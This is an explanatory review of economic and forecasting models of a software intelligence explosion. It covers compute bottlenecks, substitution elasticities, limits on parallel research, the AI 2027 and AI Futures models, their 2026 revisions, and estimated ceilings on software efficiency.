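| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson and Eth assumed that ρ was 0 in their earlier analysis of a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI researchers argued for about −0.4, the value that the economists Oberfield and Raval found for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concluded that software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before a lack of compute stopped the acceleration. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100 times.

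The ceiling depends heavily on both α and ρ, though Davidson treats α as less important. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input, as Epoch AI assumed in its estimate for OpenAI, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to less than 8.

### Do estimates from other industries apply?

Davidson gives several reasons to think that ρ is closer to 0 in AI research. Economic estimates of ρ are unreliable, and they usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A takeoff would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

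Most studies also measure effects over a short period, while longer studies tend to find values nearer 0. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms gradually invent production methods that make better use of whatever is abundant. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could plan a reorganisation that quickly, but testing the new methods would still require experiments, which would run no faster.

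Davidson gives an extreme toy example in which AI replaces an experiment by doing all of the experiment's arithmetic in its own reasoning. This wouldn't help with a fixed stock of chips, because the reasoning would use far more computation than the experiment.

Economic studies also compare larger workforces with smaller ones, whereas a takeoff would produce smarter and faster researchers. This difference matters only if intelligence does more than substitute for extra workers. A smarter AI that just does the work of a hundred others adds to L, and the ceiling stays at 32. But if it gets twice as much out of every experiment, the effect is the same as doubling K, and the ceiling rises to 64.

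Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. He argues that unlimited researchers could improve every part of the process, and that they would need only one way to improve AI without large experiments, such as building better tools for existing models. He bases these views on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could reasonably believe the maximum is low.

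A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argued that the ratio of labour to compute in AI has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive evidence that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple formula. But the ratio has fallen, because compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers. A takeoff on fixed chips would raise it, so this history is only indirect evidence about a shortage of compute.

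Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year.

### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers that was based on AI companies' own choices. Their data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If it can easily replace researchers, companies should have spent a larger share of their research budgets on it as a result.

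Whitfill and Wu measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage increase in compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It is related to ρ by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and research speed has a ceiling only if they are complements. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute substitutes.

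They then repeated the analysis with large experiments as the input, because researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. These runs have grown enormously, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as computation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace these experiments with labour. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

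The same spending pattern thus supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether the input became cheaper or more expensive. Taken literally, a σ of 0 is hard to believe, since AI labour already seems to speed up research at leading companies. But the large gap between the estimates shows that they depend heavily on how large researchers' experiments need to be.

The data cannot answer this question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate of −0.10 really measures how staff numbers moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over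 time.

The evidence for substitution is also weaker than the estimate of 2.58 suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate to 1.49, and a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, which makes labour and compute mild complements. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of more than 300 times today's speed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The categories may differ from those in the news report, but the contrast with a ratio of one to three shows how uncertain the basic quantities are. Newer theory has not resolved this uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence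 Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves limits on experiment compute to future research.

### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

Davidson argues that research depends on the number of experiments, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. When software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so the total research effort, F, doubles whatever the value of ρ:

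growth rate of S = a × F(S × K, S × L)^λ × S^(−β) ∝ S^(λ−β)

S is the level of software, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. The condition has the same form in a model without compute limits, so an explosion is possible even if labour and compute are complements. Whitfill and Wu originally concluded that, with complements, an explosion would require discoveries to become easier as software improved. A reader pointed out the error, and they agreed with the correction.

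The correction also lowers their estimate of σ. If better algorithms made experiments cheaper, the price of research compute fell more than chip prices did. Companies' response was then smaller relative to the price change, which moves the estimate from 2.58 closer to 1, though not below it.

The argument fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments. As Whitfill and Wu explain, better algorithms make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient by the same proportion. If the company uses the savings to train a more capable model, its experiments have to scale up too, so it can run no more of them than before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that a software-driven explosion would be impossible under these conditions, but describe the evidence on compute limits as mixed.

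A company could avoid the problem for a while by making its models more efficient instead of more capable. It could then run more AI researchers and experiments, and later use the larger workforce to develop smarter AI. But experiments consist mostly of training, while AI researchers run on inference. If training efficiency improves more slowly than inference efficiency, and experiments and research labor are complements, experiments would still limit the intelligence explosion.

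Researchers could also get around limited compute by learning from smaller experiments. Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that researchers didn't need a fixed number of such experiments, but weaker evidence about a takeoff, because the shortage may have mattered less when researchers were also scarce.

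According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a research team at the University of Chicago found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also tend to need the most compute to find and validate. The transformer partly fits this pattern. Its advantage over the older LSTM grew about fourfold when runs used thirty times as much compute, so small tests would have underestimated the advantage but still shown the transformer to be the better design.

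### Limits on working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, a company might not be able to use every AI researcher it could run. The growth law partly accounts for this with λ, which reduces the benefit of adding researchers. With λ at 0.3, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 8 times as fast. But the law has no upper limit, so a trillion times as many would make progress about 4,000 times as fast.

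In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article summarising a longer paper, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once.

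Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, calls such tools parallelisation technology and treats them as a separate input to research. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the technology for dividing and combining their work. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been the scarcer input, but this could change if automation multiplies their number very quickly. He distinguishes three cases:

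- Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, so the standard prediction of an explosion still holds.
- It lags behind the growth of research inputs but stays ahead of technology as a whole, so the explosion is slower but still happens.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

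In a simple extension of the growth law, the effect of this depends on *r*, the returns to software research. Suppose each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, but increases the number that can work together productively by only *p* doublings. Once this limit takes effect, progress accelerates only if *p* × *r* is above 1. Nobody has measured *p*, but acceleration requires it to be above 0.83 with Davidson and Houlden's *r* of 1.2, and only above 0.25 with the *r* of 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland derived for AI 2027's earliest stage.

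One source of the limit is what Trammell calls serial depth, which means that some of the calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments in parallel, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because there are too many. Even if each setting were a single binary digit, a model with 10 trillion settings would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions.

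The need to coordinate also limits parallel work. AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from each other's results and combine their discoveries. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises Brooks's law as the claim that the amount of communication grows with the square of a team's size, so a team ten times as large has about a hundred times as much communication to manage. Copies of one AI have an advantage because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell therefore allows for a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, but still expects a finite limit.

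He also grants that AI could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and some economic models suggest that their staying would greatly help technological progress. They could eventually be more diverse than human teams, although today's copies share the same biases. Each AI could also become smarter and develop better research taste. The argument about numbers doesn't apply to this last possibility, because better judgement makes each researcher's work more valuable without creating more work to coordinate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise notes that the standard model describes an explosion of labour, and calls it something of a lower bound because AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence.

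Better taste doesn't remove serial depth, however. A well-chosen experiment can take just as long to run as a poorly chosen one.

### How AI 2027 allowed for these limits

Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for scarce compute in their multipliers by using their survey-based guess that a company with a tenth of its compute would keep 40% of its research speed. In their estimate, having faster workers multiplies research speed by 7 and having more of them multiplies it by 3, so 900 times as much labour makes research 21 times as fast, before any adjustment for the workers' ability or diversity. For the same increase in labour, research becomes 15 times as fast under Davidson and Houlden's formula and 10 times as fast under the production function with a ρ of −0.2.

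The survey behind that guess hints at a ceiling that this method leaves out. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked its six respondents how fast research would go with ten times as much compute, and the median answer was only 1.18 times as fast. With a tenth of the compute, the answer was 60% of the current speed. A tenfold cut therefore slows research more than a tenfold increase speeds it up, as one would expect if labour and compute are complements. Both answers fit the production function with a ρ of about −0.6 and a weight on compute of about 12%, which gives a ceiling of roughly 40 times today's speed. Six people's guesses are too few to support that number, but they also don't support the assumption that labour can keep making up for scarce compute.

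A common objection to AI 2027 relies on Amdahl's law, under which the share of a process that stays slow limits how much the whole process can speed up. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of research time, research can never be more than ten times as fast. This is the production function with ρ = −1 and a weight of 10% on the slow task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could change which tasks researchers do as well as how fast they do them. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, then by Amdahl's law research can become at most twice as fast. But if AI also chooses experiments that are several times as valuable, each hour spent running them produces more progress, and the total speedup can exceed two.

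The reply is correct, but it makes AI 2027 depend heavily on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect limited hardware and waiting times to cause sharply diminishing returns unless AI gets better at choosing experiments. They guess that the best possible AI could be at least a thousand times better at this than the best humans. If one experiment in ten now succeeds, perfect selection among equally valuable ideas would produce at most a tenfold gain, so the rest would have to come from better ideas.

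### What slows the start and what ends the acceleration

Limited experiment compute probably wouldn't prevent a fast start. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute for AI labour equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million, if expert-level AI takes about as much compute to run as today's systems. With a ρ of −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour would still make research ten times as fast.

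Sustaining the acceleration is harder because each doubling of labour helps less as labour becomes abundant, which lowers the effective value of *r*. At a ρ of −0.2 with equal weights, acceleration stops once labour reaches (2r − 1)⁵ times its current level, where *r* is the value at today's mix of labour and compute. That multiple is about 5 if *r* is 1.2, 240 if it is 2, and 17,000 if it is 4. Forethought concludes that compute limits in this range would matter little until labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. That is roughly true of the speed of research in the early stages, but acceleration could end much sooner. With an *r* of 1.2, a company that suddenly had a thousand times as much labour would speed up at once and then start to slow down.

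Steps that must happen one after another affect takeoff from the beginning. Chan and colleagues report that a frontier training run can take three months or more, while AI 2027's calculated stages last about five, four and two months. At three months per run, a company would have time for one full run in each of the first two stages and none in the last. It could save time by improving an existing model or training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much. The AI Futures Project now includes a training delay in its model.

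Coordination limits probably matter more later, when the number of AI researchers has outgrown the methods for organising them. In AI 2027's model, they would mainly reduce the factor of 3 for parallel labour. Removing that factor entirely would lower the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher from 25 to about 8. If the later multipliers fell in proportion, the calculated takeoff would last about two years instead of ten months. The multiplier's later rise from 25 to 2,000 comes from better judgement, so Trammell's argument about the number of researchers does not affect it directly.

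Acceleration could also stop because AI improves some parts of software much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and less with work whose results take a lot, such as designing new architectures. If two necessary processes each use half of a company's compute and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could also speed up the research that requires compute-heavy experiments.

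## The AI Futures Model: why its authors now expect a slower takeoff

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 simulates how AI research makes AI better at research, whereas AI 2027's forecast relied on guesses about human research time. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median takeoff from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is slower than AI 2027's, mainly because AI takes longer to get better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Project still gives a 38% chance to a takeoff as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year.

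### How the model works

The simulation is a loop:

1. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The company divides its human coders and AI agents among the tasks as efficiently as it can, but the slowest tasks hold back the rest.
2. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company gets through.
3. Research taste determines how much each experiment is worth. Multiplying the number of experiments by their worth gives research effort.
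4. Research effort raises software efficiency, though each gain takes more effort than the last.
5. Better software gives the next AI more effective compute, as does training compute, which grows along a path that the forecasters projected in advance.

In the AI Futures Model, improvements in coding speed up research less and less. A hundred times as many coders count as only ten times as much coding labour, and no amount of labour can fully replace experiment compute. The forecasters' 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding is 2-fold to 201-fold. Once AI has automated coding, most further gains have to come from better research taste or more chips.

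The model measures taste in standard deviations from the median researcher. In Lifland's December inputs, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile chooses experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI moves up this scale steadily as effective compute grows and replaces the human researchers it surpasses. The model extends the same rule far beyond the human range, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median is about 45 times as good at choosing experiments, though nobody knows whether that is realistic.

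The milestones also changed. Takeoff now starts with the Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff. Under the new definition, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to match the research taste of the best human researcher, but no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The model adds top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. ASI has to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

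### The taste-only singularity

Uplift is the AI Futures Project's newer name for the progress multiplier. A taste-only singularity happens if, after AI has fully automated AI research, better taste alone makes each doubling of uplift faster than the last. The definition leaves out improvements in coding, new chips and any limits to intelligence. Whether a taste-only singularity happens depends on three quantities:

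- how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than the median researcher's;
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows;
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The first two determine *m*, the number of times taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute. The third is β, the exponent that makes progress harder as software improves. If the number of experiments stays constant, the equations are:

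growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

S is software efficiency, and each doubling of uplift takes *b* times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *m* is larger than β, which makes *b* less than 1. The ratio m/β plays the same role as *r*, the returns to software research. AI 2027's values of *r*, 2.77 and 1.56, give a *b* of 0.64 and 0.78, or about 0.7 overall.

In the new model, Lifland's median inputs give an *m* of 0.248 and a β of 0.315. That makes *b* about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes three months, six doublings (a 64-fold increase in uplift) take about nine months when *b* is 0.7 and about two and a half years when it is 1.2.

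The uncertainty around this median is wide. In 38% of simulations *b* is below 1, and in 17% it is below 0.7, low enough to make the feedback at least as strong as in AI 2027. Takeoff can also be fast without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps getting more chips and improving its coding.

### Why the estimate changed

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to the second quantity, how quickly AI's taste improves. AI 2027 had already estimated the gap between top and median researchers, and the new estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find is fairly favourable to a fast takeoff. With β at 0.315, a *b* of 0.7 requires an *m* of about 0.65. AI 2027's median therefore implied that taste improves about 2.6 times as fast with each doubling of effective compute.

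The forecasters based the lower rate on how quickly past AI systems moved through the human range on various metrics. This gives the new estimate some basis in data, but the evidence is indirect, because researchers usually track abilities that are easy to score, and good judgement about experiments is hard to score.

Lifland's median m/β is 0.79, compared with an *r* of 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's analysis for Forethought. Their figure also includes the benefit of running more and faster copies of an AI, while Lifland's includes only the benefit of better taste. The AI Futures Project focuses on taste because it expects taste to drive any software intelligence explosion, and it considers the number of parallel workers a less natural unit.

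### How growing compute affects very slow and very fast takeoffs

In the AI Futures Model, unlike in AI 2027, the company keeps getting more chips during takeoff, which shortens the slowest takeoffs. More training compute improves the AI's research taste, which speeds up software research further.

In Lifland's median case, *m* is only slightly below β, so even modest growth in compute has a large effect. Under the equations above, software efficiency would eventually double about 3.7 times for every doubling of training compute, and more than that if the company also ran more experiments. Many simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach ASI within a few years.

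The AI Futures Project says that including compute growth makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely, though it bases this on what it calls a "shallow investigation". More chips can't slow down any particular simulation, so the effect on fast takeoffs has to be indirect. A model that includes experiment compute attributes some past progress to new chips and therefore less to labour, so a sudden increase in AI labour on nearly the same chips achieves less. The AI Futures Project gives the new way of estimating *b* as the main reason for the lower chance of a fast takeoff.

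### Forecasts outside the model

Lifland and Kokotajlo both expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted. The median simulation with Lifland's inputs takes about five years from the AC to ASI, but Lifland's own median was about two years and Kokotajlo's about a year and a half. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff in less than a year from 26% to 30%, and in less than three years from 43% to 60%.

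Lifland's main reason was that the model leaves out automated chip design, automated chip production and the effects of AI on the wider economy. These take longer to have an effect than software research, but they might matter within a year. AI companies with abundant labour could also move to research that needs less compute. Lifland thought unknown errors in the model would probably make takeoff slower, but gave this less weight.

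Takeoff speed is also related to the date when takeoff starts. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a lower *b* than AI 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. Some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, and the forecasters assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably improves quickly in taste.

Kokotajlo doubts that early takeoffs are faster. If the AC arrives late, the world will have far more computing power by then. The first systems to reach the milestone may also use compute very inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement.

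### METR's criticism

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them, which controls how AI's time horizon grows, can move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Time horizon is the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. If each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, the AC arrives much sooner. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined to settle whether doublings do get easier.

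The criticism applies to the date of the AC, not directly to the speed of takeoff, because time horizon no longer affects the results after the AC arrives. The date still affects takeoff speed indirectly. The model projects slower growth in compute after about 2030, so a company that reaches the AC in 2049 would get new chips more slowly during takeoff.

Takeoff speed is sensitive to how quickly taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs, including the AC's initial taste, can make the time from the AC to ASI longer than six and a half years.

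Kwa's alternative model has eight parameters. It has no separate variable for taste and assumes AI never automates all research, so METR presents it as a model of timelines, not takeoff. In most of its simulations, research output still reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. AI research could therefore speed up greatly without a taste-only singularity, though over years instead of months.

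### The August 2026 revision

By spring 2026, AI was improving at coding faster than the forecasters had expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues reduced the model's dependence on time horizons by adding forecasts based on coding speedups and AI company revenue.

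In the December version, the AI became more capable as soon as its software improved. In August, the AI Futures Project added a training delay, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. Davidson and Houlden had found that training time made almost no difference, but in their test the company used some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs.

New evidence on research taste supported a faster takeoff. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland raised two inputs in response, and the same research influenced Halstead's estimates. Kokotajlo left his estimates unchanged because his taste slope, the rate at which AI's research taste improves, was already higher than theirs.

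The table gives each forecaster's median inputs and the *b* those inputs would imply if β stayed at 0.315 and Lifland's taste slope was already 2.1 in December.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Value of the top researcher's experiments relative to the median researcher's | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
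| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

On these assumptions, Kokotajlo's and Halstead's median inputs produce a taste-only singularity, but Lifland's do not. Their inputs differ little compared with the uncertainty about any of these numbers, but they fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration. The December finding that progress slows in the median case therefore depends on whose inputs the model uses.

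In August, the three forecasters' median dates for the AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo and Lifland again expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted, Lifland mainly because of automation in chip production and the wider economy.

Halstead adjusted the time from the AC to TED-AI in both directions. Halstead capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for automated chip research. Each simulation also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. The forecasters had only recently included one such step, the need to retrain models.

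### The November 2026 update

The 1.7-fold speedup implied by METR's estimates for Anthropic surprised the forecasters. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the most aggressive forecast, the model's probability of a speedup that large by November had been below 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date for an SAR of February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates were later, because this ruled out many of the simulations in which AI's contribution was growing fastest. Simpler extrapolations gave dates for the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028.

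The forecasters expect an SAR in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If the SAR and TED-AI both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

The simulations that pass this filter probably also have fast takeoffs, since large early speedups are associated with strong feedback from taste. But so few simulations fit the evidence that the model may have a flaw filtering can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a flaw and reached no firm conclusion.

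Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, agrees that the forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from an SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats this step as more AI research, so evidence that research is speeding up also moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI would first need data from fields outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. METR's evidence from Anthropic has no bearing on that argument. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its model converts research ability into general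 ability only very roughly.

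## Ceilings on software efficiency

If returns to software research stay above 1, the growth law behind most takeoff models makes software infinitely good in a finite time. Real software has limits, and Davidson and Houlden point out that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform as well as a top expert. A model therefore needs a software ceiling, which is the largest gain in software efficiency it allows before progress stops.

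GATE slows progress steadily as software approaches the ceiling:

growth rate of S = g × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S₀)

S is software efficiency, S₀ is its starting level, S_max is the ceiling, and g is the growth rate that research would produce without a ceiling. When S has covered half the orders of magnitude between S₀ and S_max, it grows at half the rate g.

Davidson and Houlden lower *r*, the returns to research, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. They accept that returns could fall much sooner than they assume, or barely fall until software is within an order of magnitude of its limit. The Full Takeoff Model simply sets a maximum, and AI 2027 does not state one.

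### Two early guesses: 10⁴ and 10¹²

GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level by default, but users can set the multiple anywhere from 50 to 10⁸. *GATE* calls the default "highly speculative" and offers three rough arguments, which point to very different values.

One argument concerns image recognition. According to a mathematical result about smooth functions, a network needs at least as many parameters as the number of training examples times the number of dimensions in the data. The paper uses this to estimate that an ideal algorithm could match a leading image classifier with 10¹¹ FLOP of training instead of 4 × 10²¹, a gain of about ten orders of magnitude. But for the number of training examples, it uses the number of categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, which is 1,000, instead of the number of training images, which is about 1.3 million. With the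 number of training images, the gain falls to between four and five orders of magnitude.

Another argument compares AI with the human brain. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Davidson's training requirement for full automation, 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, is twelve orders of magnitude higher. This comparison is the basis for the Full Takeoff Model's default ceiling of 10¹². At that ceiling, AI would learn as efficiently as a person.

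The last argument extrapolates from past progress. Algorithms for language and vision have improved by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four since 2014, and *GATE* considers another four more likely than not. This matches the default ceiling but is a poor argument for it, because if software will probably improve by at least four more orders of magnitude, the ceiling is probably higher. GATE defines its ceiling as the limit of current deep learning, so a new approach to AI could exceed it. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a 10,000-fold ceiling far too low.

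### Learning more efficiently than a brain

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much improvement will remain possible once AI has fully automated AI research. They suppose that a company trains this AI on 10²⁸ FLOP and that, when running, it does as much per operation as a human expert's brain. Training it would then take four orders of magnitude more computation than a human lifetime of learning. Because both amounts of computation are uncertain, they widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

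They then list ways in which a system could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience relative to the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain | 3 to 100 times |
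| Combining the strengths of different people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than the one evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their internal states directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains gives between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

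The largest item has a weak basis. It comes from the Chinchilla scaling rule, which recommends training a language model on about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, per parameter. A brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but, at one data point a second, takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. If the rule applied to brains, a network trained in the recommended proportions could match a brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Taken literally, this means a network of around 500 million parameters, a third the size of GPT-2, could perform as well as a human brain. But a second of human experience contains far more information than a fragment of text, so the brain may have much less to gain from extra data. Without this item, the list gives about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude.

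Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the same list but starts from a hypothetical model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP. That puts the gap between AI and the brain at five orders of magnitude and the total at 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The range of 6 to 16 may still be too narrow. At its lower end, software can still improve a millionfold after automation, but the largest gain Davidson and Houlden found in the historical record was a hundredfold, over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. At the upper end, they think two items, biological constraints and the learning algorithm, could plausibly be worth more than the values in the table. They describe the estimate as partly guesswork and an especially uncertain input to their model.

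### The ceilings on one scale

The published ceilings have different starting points. To compare them, the table below assumes that software improved by half an order of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2025. Like Davidson and Houlden, it allows for three more orders of magnitude of improvement between 2025 and the full automation of AI research. For the Forethought note, it assumes that the model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP is the one that automates research.

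| Estimate | Published ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Starting point | Room left in 2025 | Room left at full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | 4 | Start of 2025 | 4 | 1 |
| GATE, range for users | 1.7 to 8 | Start of 2025 | 1.7 to 8 | 0 to 5 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 12 | 2020 algorithms | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 6 to 16 | Full automation of AI research | 9 to 19 | 6 to 16 |
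| Forethought | 9 to 15 | Model trained on 10²⁹ FLOP | 12 to 18 | 9 to 15 |

On this scale, the Full Takeoff Model's ceiling is near the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, even though its value of 12 looks typical of that range. GATE's default ceiling is well below the range and is also the most sensitive to the rate of software progress before automation. Epoch AI warns that published estimates of that rate are very uncertain. If software improved tenfold a year from 2025, it would reach GATE's ceiling by the start of 2029.

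Part of the difference may come from what the numbers measure. Davidson and Houlden are referring to gains in capability from a fixed amount of training compute, while GATE's image-recognition argument is about how little compute could reproduce an existing capability. The first kind of gain can be much larger.

### A limit on the progress multiplier

AI 2027 has no software ceiling. Kokotajlo and Lifland only guess that the progress multiplier levels off somewhere well above 1,000, and they put little effort into estimating the limit. In their scenario, the multiplier keeps rising after superintelligence and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035.

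They start from the wide spread of human research taste. The best researcher at a leading AI company has roughly 3 times the taste of the company's median researcher, who they think has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. They doubt that today's best researchers happen to be close to a limit.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how far away the limit might be by analogy with Lindy's law, which holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. Similarly, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best researchers as today's best are above their ordinary peers. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with about ten times the taste of today's best researchers, roughly the level of the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR).

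That figure is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's other assumptions. AI 2027 assumes that research ability within a company is lognormally distributed, and in the later AI Futures Model each standard deviation multiplies research taste by about 1.5. On those assumptions, the best researcher in a pool of 10 million would be only about twice as good as the best in a pool of 10,000, and the best in a pool of 10 billion about three times as good. A tenfold gain would require extreme talent to be much more common than a lognormal distribution predicts.

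Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that AI designers could build systems that surpass any possible human, because they can change a network's size, structure and way of learning. This argument doesn't depend on the human distribution, but they don't derive a number from it either. They compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

The 1,000,000 figure is partly symbolic. The multiplier compares AI with unaided humans, so it is infinite for discoveries that humans could never make. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest thinking of 1,000,000 as a loose average over fields where the multiplier is 1,000, fields where it is much higher and fields where it is infinite.

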